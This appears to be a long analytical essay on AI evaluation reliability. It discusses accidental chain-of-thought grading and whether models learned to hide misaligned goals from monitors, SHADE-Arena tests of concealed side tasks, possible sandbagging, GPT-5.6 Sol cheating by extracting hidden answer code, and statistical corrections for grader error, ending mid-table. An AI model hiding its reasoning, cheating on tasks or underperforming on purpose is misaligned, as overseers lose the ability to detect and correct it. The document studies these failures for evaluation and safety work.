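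Redwood Research points out that slightly different instructions might plausibly change 3% of verdicts. Against that background, the comparison could easily miss a grader that changed its verdict in 1% of cases because of the reasoning. If so, the affected training would be equivalent to

1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

in which the reasoning determined the reward. According to Redwood Research, that is more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitorability. It is a deliberately pessimistic estimate, since the 1.5% may refer to only part of the training.

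The calculation assumes that the effect of weak pressure is proportional to its strength and to the number of trajectories. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the usual variation in reward, training on ten million trajectories would change the reasoning about as much as training on 1,000 in which it accounts for all the variation. Redwood Research derives this from a simplified theory of training and knows of no strong evidence against it, but says the companies' own training teams probably know much more.

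A more sensitive test would be to change only the chain of thought in a finished trajectory and have the same grader score it again. Redwood Research suggested this to find out whether a grader can read the reasoning at all. Repeating the test many times would also average out the grader's random variation and show how much the reasoning affects the score. The edits would have to include statements evaluators care about, such as an admission of cheating, because a grader might ignore a change of style but lower the score for an admission.

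### Whether the models became harder to monitor

OpenAI tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and it stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research had no major objections to how OpenAI calculates this score. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault, and the score was no different.

Repeating the training without the fault is the most direct test of what the fault did, because the rest of the training stays the same. Training runs can also differ by chance, though, so a single rerun can only reveal an effect larger than the normal variation between runs. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the only evidence for that model is that the score held steady. Something else in the training could have raised monitorability while the fault lowered it.

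Anthropic's evidence is less reassuring. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret side task without revealing the secret one. Among transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8%, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. In April, Anthropic said the exposed reasoning had plausibly contributed to this ability, but that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, although it saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful.

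It is hard to tell how much of the rise to 3.8% came from the exposure. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic says the gap was larger than between previous releases. A more capable model might keep secrets better regardless of what its graders had read. On a second test of secret side tasks, which Anthropic considers closer to how its staff use the model, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

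Comparing tasks within one model would avoid the difference in capability. The error affected only three kinds of task, so Anthropic could test whether Mythos Preview hides more in its reasoning on office work than on programming. A commenter on Redwood Research's post raised a similar question. A clear difference would suggest that the exposure had an effect, provided the two kinds of task didn't already differ in this respect. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the exposure had no effect, because a habit learned on office work could spread to everything the model does.

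SHADE-Arena measures whether a model can hide its reasoning when told to, not how often it does so unprompted. Redwood Research suspects that scoring the reasoning mostly affects how often. The model would learn to leave out what it doesn't need to write down, but wouldn't get better at doing complex tasks in secret. If so, tests of whether a model can hide its reasoning could miss most of the damage.

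### Finding no effect and having no effect

The tests of OpenAI's models were good at detecting widespread damage and poor at detecting rare damage. Suppose that before seeing the results, an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the fault damaged monitorability broadly, a 5% chance that it suppressed one rare kind of statement, and an 85% chance that it did nothing. Suppose also that the tests would miss broad damage 5% of the time, and would show no effect 95% of the time in the other two cases. The tests then show no effect:

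| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of seeing no effect | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad damage | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| One rare kind of statement suppressed | 5% | 95% | 5.5% |
| No damage | 85% | 95% | 93.9% |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds generally. The result nearly rules out broad damage and cuts the total chance of any damage from 15% to about 6%. It doesn't make the rare effect less likely, because the tests would have looked the same with or without that effect.

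Redwood Research describes a scenario of this sort. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote that it had a misaligned goal of gaining power, and that the grader lowered the reward in those trajectories and nowhere else. Since the grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, the share that received this penalty would be

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review gives the product as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) In ten million trajectories there would be only 150 penalties. They would all push in the same direction, however, and if nothing else in training rewarded the model for mentioning the goal, it could gradually learn to leave it out.

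None of OpenAI's tests would have detected this. A grader that changed its verdict in 0.1% of cases would not stand out from a background of 3%. The monitorability score would stay constant, because the rest of the reasoning would not have changed. An evaluator who looked for the goal in the finished model's reasoning would find nothing, just as they would with a model that never had such a goal.

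OpenAI also ran experiments on how much scoring it takes to change a model's reasoning. In all but one, graders scored the reasoning in more samples than during the training of any affected released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. It is less convinced about rare statements of misaligned goals, which might respond to training at a different speed. An experiment could test this by giving a model a rare habit of admitting something, penalising the admission in a few trajectories, and measuring how quickly the habit disappears.

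Checking transcripts from the start of the affected training could rule out the 0.1% scenario with less work. If a model had mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of trajectories, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one mention. OpenAI may already know the answer if its staff or automatic monitors have checked enough transcripts. It told Redwood Research that it considered the scenario unlikely but could not share its reasons.

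Redwood Research concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern Redwood would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. For example, if news of the accidental scoring had raised an evaluator's estimate of some risk from 1% to 2%, the evidence would bring it back down to 1.2%. The 80% is not the chance that the models are unharmed. Redwood Research put the chance that the models had learned to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things at perhaps 3%.

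The judgment also depends on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood Research mostly disregarded statements that OpenAI made without supporting evidence. A reader who gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt would find its case stronger. One who suspected it of publishing only favourable results would not find it convincing at all unless OpenAI released more information. The amount of reinforcement learning, which determines how much a weak effect could build up, is commercially sensitive.

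### Which earlier results to keep

A grading bug affects a score that evaluators can often recompute. No such correction is available for statements that a model may have learned not to write. Evaluators can still separate the results that depend on unscored reasoning from those that don't:

| Earlier evidence | What accidental scoring could have done | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote that it was cheating | Discouraged admissions, which makes this one no less credible | Keep it, but treat the number of admissions as a minimum |
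| Readers found no plan to misbehave | Removed the plan from the text and left the behaviour | Give it less weight, especially for rare behaviour |
| One model mentioned being tested less often than another | Affected one model more than the other | Don't treat the difference as a difference in awareness |
| A monitor that saw only actions found nothing | Had no direct effect on what the monitor saw | Keep it |
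| The model failed a capability test | Hidden a plan to fail on purpose | Keep the pass rate, and look for other evidence that the model was trying |

The third row applies to Opus 4.6, which mentioned being in a test much less often than Opus 4.5 in AISI's runs. The accidental scoring may not explain this difference, because Anthropic estimates that it affected only 0.2% of Opus 4.6's training episodes, and the two models also differ in other ways.

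An overall conclusion can survive the loss of some of its evidence. The main argument in Anthropic's August report includes separate claims about models' ability to act covertly, experience with earlier models, and the results of alignment tests. Redwood Research acknowledges that Anthropic did not rely heavily on monitorability when it assessed the risk from Mythos Preview. The SHADE-Arena result can still be used as a measure of secret-keeping, whatever caused the rise, although Anthropic could not rule out that the model deliberately did badly on the test.

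In Redwood Research's scenario, much of the monitoring would still work. A model that had learned not to discuss its goals in general terms would probably still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, because nothing had trained it to hide such plans. Developers could still catch many harmful actions, but they would lose early evidence that the model was misaligned and the chance to study the problem before it caused harm.

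Scoring a model's reasoning in training can also affect later models trained on its outputs. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, and Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, in a chain that goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer that fixes its graders but reuses the old transcripts may pass on this habit, and a rerun that starts from those transcripts wouldn't reveal it. Evaluators should therefore ask whether a grader read the reasoning of the model being tested or of any earlier model whose outputs were used to train it.

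Training can put pressure on a model's reasoning even if the reasoning was never scored. When graders score only the answers, the model may learn to make them look good and then apply the same habits to its reasoning. Redwood Research thinks that either this spillover or inheritance from earlier models could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental scoring at OpenAI, so it warns against focusing too much on preventing such scoring.

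### Whether the companies' processes are good enough

Redwood Research worried more about Anthropic repeating the error than about the harm from any one instance. Many of a developer's safeguards, such as keeping certain tests out of training, work only if the developer carries them out correctly. If a company can't reliably keep graders from reading the chain of thought, outsiders have less reason to trust it with the other safeguards. Redwood also expects such mistakes to become more common as AI systems take over more of the development work.

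Redwood Research estimated that someone who inspected 100 random grader inputs, knowing what to look for, would probably have noticed the 8% error. The table applies the same idea to the August estimates, on the assumption that the inspector recognises every case.

| Model | Estimated share of episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance that 100 random episodes include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
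| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

An inspection of this size would have caught the largest leaks but probably missed the smallest. It would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching the earlier error, which exposed less than 0.01% of samples. Automatic checks on every training environment are better suited to faults that small. Redwood Research thought that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks. These time estimates are rough, since Redwood called its account of what had gone wrong inside Anthropic wild speculation.

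Anthropic partly agreed with the criticism. It said in its April update that the errors it had found did not pose significant safety risks at Mythos Preview's level of ability, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. The August report listed further failures. In one, filters meant to keep transcripts from a study of deceptive models out of the training data had been misconfigured for several model generations without anyone noticing.

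Anthropic handled another fault in that report more thoroughly. Because of a bug, an early version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was trained to imitate bad behaviour that it was only supposed to learn to report. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the faulty data. Thezvi welcomed the restart and thought that, if the published mistakes were representative, the overall rate was no worse than expected. But he worried that mistakes could combine and that the report might omit worse ones.

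Outsiders are poorly placed to check how much pressure training has put on a model's reasoning. When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure, partly because the models wrote so openly about intending to misbehave. OpenAI then disclosed its own accidental scoring. The models' openness had shown that any pressure was not overwhelming, but it had not ruled pressure out. METR's outside review of the August report's section on misalignment could not settle the matter either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

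The evidence supports both OpenAI's view that broad damage to its models is unlikely and the critics' view that Anthropic's processes were inadequate. These views are compatible because a fault can do little harm and still show that a company would have missed a worse one. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's later assessment makes it doubtful that the harm was small.

Anthropic's new controls are meant to keep the share of affected episodes below 0.1%, according to a news report carried by Webull, a trading platform. That would be a large improvement on 2.7%, but the earlier Opus 4.6 error was already well below that limit, even though it occurred near the end of training. A limit on the total share therefore needs to be paired with a stricter limit for the final stages and a test of whether the exposed reasoning changed any rewards.

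## Recomputing a score once the assumption is known to be false

Most faults in tasks, graders and statistics are easier to repair than accidental scoring during training, because the evaluator still has the runs or can repeat them. The valid repair depends on how much the evaluator knows about the error.

| What the evaluator knows | Repair | When it is valid | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which marks are wrong | Rescore the saved runs | The fault changed the marks but not what the agents did | CORE-Bench's rounding tolerance |
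| How the fault changed what the agents did | Fix it and run the tasks again | The same model and settings are still available | The cyber range that gave models too much starting access |
| Which runs the fault hit, but not their correct results | Drop those runs | The fault struck regardless of whether the agent would have succeeded | A power cut partway through an evaluation |
| How often the grader errs, but not where | Correct the average statistically | People have measured the error rates on comparable runs | A language model grader |
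| Only how many results are in doubt | Report the lowest and highest possible scores | Always, though the range may be too wide to be useful | Tasks that won't run on the evaluator's machines |
| That the score no longer tracks the skill | Withdraw the measure | Too few sound tasks remain, or nobody can tell which they are | SWE-bench Pro |

The repairs near the top need fewer assumptions, so evaluators should try them first. Rescoring takes the least work. If a grader wrongly required agents to exceed a threshold instead of reaching it, the evaluator can check the saved submissions to see which agents reached it. But if the harness had marked correct answers as wrong while agents could still change them, some agents would have replaced them with worse ones, and the evaluator would have to run the task again.

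Dropping a broken task for every model leaves them all with the same, shorter test. Dropping individual runs because of what the agent did is riskier, because each model's behaviour then determines which tasks count towards its score.

### Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

Suppose a language model has graded 1,000 runs and passed 40% of them. The evaluator knows that the model misgraded some runs, but not which ones. The model passes 90% of real successes (its sensitivity) and fails 85% of real failures (its specificity).

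The observed pass rate is made up of real successes that the grader passed and real failures that it passed by mistake:

observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers above, the true rate is (0.40 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75, or about 33%. As a check, in 1,000 runs the grader would pass 300 of the 333 real successes and wrongly pass 100 of the 667 real failures, which gives 400 passes and matches the observed rate of 40%.

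Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language model graders and show that the same grader can err in either direction. Here, the grader overstates true rates below 60% and understates those above. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would score 30%, and one that succeeds 80% would score 75%, so the grader shrinks a 60-point gap to 45.

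### How uncertain the corrected rate is

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the grader's error rates by having people mark some runs as well. Let *p* be the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. If the grader marked *n* runs, and people found *m*₁ successes and *m*₀ failures in their own sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

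[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

The three terms in the square brackets come from the limited number of graded runs, the uncertain specificity and the uncertain sensitivity. The divisor magnifies all of them. Suppose people mark 200 further runs and find about 67 successes and 133 failures:

| Treatment of the grader | Estimate | 95% interval |
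|---|---|---|
| Treat it as perfect | 40% | 37% to 43% |
| Correct it, with error rates known exactly | 33% | 29% to 37% |
| Correct it, with error rates estimated from 200 runs | 33% | 26% to 41% |

The uncorrected result has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true rate. Grading an unlimited number of runs would only reduce the corrected result's margin of error from 7.5 to 6.3 percentage points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human marks.

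Evaluators can also find the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On a calibration set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for both error rates, and reported the middle 95% of the results. This method accounts for chance in the calibration set but assumes that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

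### When the formula fails

The divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how much better the grader is than guessing. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that ignores the answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists a better-than-chance grader among the formula's assumptions. A grader only slightly better than chance isn't much use either, because a divisor of 0.1 turns an error of 2 points in the observed rate into an error of 20 points in the corrected one.

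The formula can also give impossible results. If the grader in the example had passed only 10% of the runs, the corrected rate would be −7%, because a grader with a specificity of 85% should pass about 15% of the runs even if every agent failed. An evaluator could round this up to zero, but should first check whether the error rates were measured on unsuitable runs.

The most dangerous failure occurs when the grader's error rates differ between the models being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the grader, its uncorrected score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

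The shared correction failed because Mistral Large was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The correction's divisor was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind Qwen to 53 points ahead. On mathematics questions, the grader did better and the models were almost tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, a statistically significant difference.

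Fiedler recommends publishing the sensitivity, specificity and divisor for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim if the divisor is small or differs between models. This makes the formula much less appealing, because an evaluator who wants to reuse one set of human marks for several models first needs marks for each model to check that reuse is safe.

### Using a small human-marked sample directly

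Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity. People mark a random sample of runs, and the evaluator measures how far the grader's average is from theirs. The evaluator then subtracts that difference from the grader's average on all the other runs:

estimate = grader's rate on the other runs − (grader's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose the grader passes 40% of 1,000 runs. In a separate random sample of 200, it passes 41%, while people pass 34% of the same runs. The grader's pass rate is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 40 − 7 = 33%. This method works however biased the grader is, because the sample contains the same bias.

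A refined version gives the grader a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the other runs − grader's rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the human marks alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variances. For the grader in the example and 200 human marks, they imply these margins of error:

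| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human marks alone | 6.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 7.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (about 0.58) | 4.9 points |

In this case, the formula gives a less precise estimate than human marks alone. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the formula in large samples. Lee and colleagues also tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the formula to improve on human marks alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

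Lee and colleagues still prefer the formula because it works when the human-marked runs have a different success rate from the runs being corrected. Suppose an evaluator reuses marks from an earlier set in which half the runs succeeded. The same grader would have passed 52.5% of that set, overstating the success rate by only 2.5 points. Prediction-powered inference would then give 37.5% instead of 33%, while the formula would still give 33%.

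Prediction-powered inference is therefore better when evaluators have human marks for a fresh random sample of the runs in question. If they have only old marks, they need to use the formula and assume that the grader still makes mistakes at the same rates. Fiedler's biology test shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

Neither method works in its basic form if people chose which transcripts to mark because they looked suspicious. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier results did not influence the choice of sample. Newer versions relax this assumption, but they must account for how the evaluator chose each run.

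### Correcting a score after an audit of failures

Some audits measure how many of the recorded failures are wrong. Suppose agents passed 500 of 1,000 runs, and the other 500 contain errors at the rates Dong and colleagues found in failed computer-use runs. Then 10.7% of the failures, or 53.5 runs, were really successes, and 4.7%, or 23.5 runs, came from broken tasks. The evaluator adds the first group to the passes and removes the second from the total:

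(500 + 53.5) / (1,000 − 23.5) = 553.5 / 976.5 ≈ 57%

The ends of the audit's 95% intervals give a range of about 54% to 61%. That range doesn't allow for wrong passes, which the audit did not look for. If 65 of the 500 passes (13%) were undeserved, the corrected rate would be back at 50%. An evaluator who publishes the 57% should therefore state that they assumed every pass was correct.

The 10.7% also doesn't apply to a stronger agent. In this example the grader passed 500 of 553.5 real successes, so its sensitivity was about 90%. If it graded an agent that really succeeded in 900 of 1,000 runs, it would wrongly fail 87 of the successes and correctly fail the 100 real failures. About 47% of the recorded failures would then be wrong. Adding back only 10.7% of them would raise the agent's score from 81% to 83%, when the true score is 90%.

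### Reporting bounds

If an evaluator can't find out how the doubtful runs should have ended, they can calculate the score twice, counting all of these runs first as failures and then as successes. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its machines. If a model solved 80% of the remaining 484, its score on all 500 would be between 77.4% and 80.6%.

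The two bounds are always 16/500, or 3.2 points, apart. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also gives 3.2 points as the maximum effect of the omission on a score. Epoch AI expects the effect to be much smaller, because models had solved 11 of the 16 tasks at least once in runs elsewhere. Bounds this narrow are enough for most purposes. With 160 doubtful tasks, the bounds would be 32 points apart, and the evaluator would have to rerun the tasks or make an assumption about them.

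### METR's regularisation mistake

METR's correction of March 2026 needed no new runs or marks. The fault was in how METR had fitted a curve to them. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR assumes that its chance of completing a task depends on the task's length *t*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit is supposed to choose the *h* and β that make the observed results most likely, which means maximising a quantity called the log-likelihood. METR's code instead maximised

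10 × log-likelihood − β².

The extra term penalised steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too flat. METR later acknowledged that it had no good reason to push the slope towards zero.

A curve that is too flat overstates the horizons of strong models and understates those of weak ones. Suppose the data clearly show that a strong model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, but the benchmark has few tasks long enough to show where its success rate drops to 50%. The fitted curve then has to be extended to longer tasks, which puts the horizon at 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the slope. With a slope of 1, the horizon is 8 hours. If the penalty flattens the slope to 0.9, it is 9.3 hours, or 17% more. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so the curve has to be extended to shorter tasks, and a flatter one reaches 50% at a shorter length.

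METR fixed the mistake on 3 March by raising the weight on the log-likelihood from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

### Checking METR's other assumptions

Finding one mistake led METR to test other choices in its analysis. It paid particular attention to Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was therefore the most sensitive to those choices.

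| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjust for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, a better performance produces a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and the logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability for a model that strong. Fitting them flattens the whole curve, which moves its 50% point toward longer tasks. With the failures removed, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. METR tried several other curves, and the reasonable ones lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

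About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model could have seen their solutions in training. Removing these tasks changed the time horizon by only 5 to 10% for most models, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Most of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of long tasks can affect the estimate.

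The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of people's individual completion times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR's staff estimate its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which makes strong models' horizons too long. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

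METR also used a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which adds noise to find out what removing it might do:

1. Estimate how much noise the task lengths already contain.
2. Add more random noise at several levels, and refit the curve to 200 altered datasets at each level.
3. Fit a trend, horizon = observed horizon × e^(*k*λ), where λ = 1 means adding as much noise as the data already had.
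4. Extend the trend back to λ = −1, which represents data without noise.

For Opus 4.6, this correction lowered the time horizon by 36%. The fitted trend implies that adding the same amount of noise again would raise the horizon by about 57%. But individual simulations with about that much extra noise showed increases of anywhere from zero to 150%, and nobody can check the extrapolation against noise-free data. METR can't rule out a true correction of anywhere from zero to 60% for leading models.

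METR concluded that the estimates produced by reasonable choices mostly stay within its published confidence intervals, and that the selection of tasks remains the largest source of uncertainty. But most of the changes lowered recent horizons, so the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is more likely to be too high than too low. A wide interval doesn't convey this.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

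The difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol was how to score runs in which it cheated. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
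| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Dropping the runs in which a model cheated is valid only if, without cheating, it would have done as well in them as it did in the rest. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in 20, fails honestly in 20 and cheats in 60. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 20%, and dropping them gives 20 out of 40, or 50%. If the model mostly cheated when it couldn't find an honest solution, its real success rate is much closer to 20%.

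The long tasks that would have shown where Sol's success rate falls had no data left. The curve therefore depended mainly on shorter tasks, which put almost no limit on how far it could extend. The top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, doesn't give the true horizon either. The resulting 11.3 hours could be too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a way to cheat. It could also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed would give better evidence than any of the three ways of scoring the cheating.

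METR endorsed none of the three figures, because they depended too much on which cheating it had detected and how it scored that cheating. METR had also warned on its results page since May that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three estimates are far above that. METR still concluded from other evidence that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

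### Withdrawing a benchmark

Repairing a benchmark makes sense as long as evaluators can identify the faulty tasks and enough sound ones remain. In 2026, OpenAI gave up on two coding benchmarks within five months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Even if all the other tasks are sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that share at 5 to 10%.

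OpenAI also found that models from three developers, including its own, could reproduce official solutions or task details from memory. It stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, one task description asked for a single space where the hidden test required two.

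Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the total could be higher. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, describes an audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is compatible with OpenAI's figure of about 30%, which also includes tasks with overly lenient tests.

The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least 10 points came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks accepted incomplete solutions. In others, a model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark's tasks are sound.

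OpenAI could have removed the flagged tasks and rescored the rest, but that would not have corrected for copying. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models were copying the official solutions from the projects' version histories. OpenAI did not name a replacement this time, and called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

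### Restating trends and thresholds

When Artificial Analysis replaced the SWE-bench Pro test with DeepSWE, the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The change of test accounts for the rise, so plotting both scores on one line would falsely suggest that the model had improved. To compare models over time, evaluators need to recompute the old scores whenever they change the measure.

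After a smaller revision in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved all its published results to the new version. The largest increase was 2.7 points. People who copy such scores also need to track versions. Raschka's *aa intelligence index* describes a program that checks the index version before updating a page of model comparisons. The program stops if anything goes wrong, so old results "cannot silently remain" among new ones.

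Recomputing every old score isn't always possible. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to different software for running them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The new tasks lowered older models' horizons and raised those of newer ones:

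| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Doublings between them | 4.7 | 5.9 |

Comparing GPT-4's old estimate with GPT-5's new one gives 5.3 doublings, which is wrong for both sets of tasks. For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR made both estimates before it found the regularisation mistake. The mistake lowered weak models' horizons and raised strong models' horizons, so it probably made growth look slightly too fast.

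METR also calculated a trend back to 2019 by combining the new estimates with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, but the two trends share their three earliest points, so the match is less reassuring than it looks. METR coloured those points differently on its chart so that readers can see where the old estimates end and the new ones begin.

A threshold may need to change along with the scale. Suppose a developer decided from METR's old estimates that a model with a 20-hour horizon would be dangerous, and the correction lowers such a model's horizon by 20%, to 16 hours. If the developer leaves the threshold at 20, a model would have to reach 25 hours on the old scale before anyone acted. But if the developer chose 20 hours because of what a person could do in that time, the threshold should stay where it is, and the developer needs to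 check again which models have crossed it.

Thresholds for graded tests have the same problem. With the grader from the earlier example, a model that truly succeeds 80% of the time scores only 75%, so it would not trigger a warning set at an uncorrected 80%. A model would need a true success rate of about 87% to trigger it.

Broken tasks can make a very high reliability threshold impossible to reach. METR has pointed out that if broken tasks limit every model to 98% on a benchmark, every model's estimated time horizon at 99% reliability would be zero, however capable the model.

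## Reporting the failure

A corrected score only helps people who learn of the correction. METR changed its time horizons on 3 March 2026, and anyone who copied one in February may still be using the old figure. An evaluator who finds a false assumption therefore needs to publish a notice that lets readers work out which of their own conclusions still hold.

### What a notice should contain

Readers need to know which property the evaluator assumed, why the evaluator believed it, when it was false, and how the error was found. They also need to know which results the error affected and in which direction, how thoroughly the evaluator searched for other cases, what the corrected figures are, and what remains unknown.

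Reports can easily omit why the evaluator believed the false assumption, but readers need to know because other results may rest on the same evidence. If the evaluator trusted a vendor's description of its network, for example, readers have grounds to doubt everything else the evaluator knows only from that vendor. Readers also need to know whether the error could have raised or lowered scores. If it could only have lowered them, findings that a model can do a task still hold.

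The notice below is for the invented network test, in which a model tried 20 times to find a flag and failed every time. The evaluator, here called Northgate, had published a claim that the model could not take over the network unaided.

| Correction to the network test of Model A, 24 March | |
|---|---|
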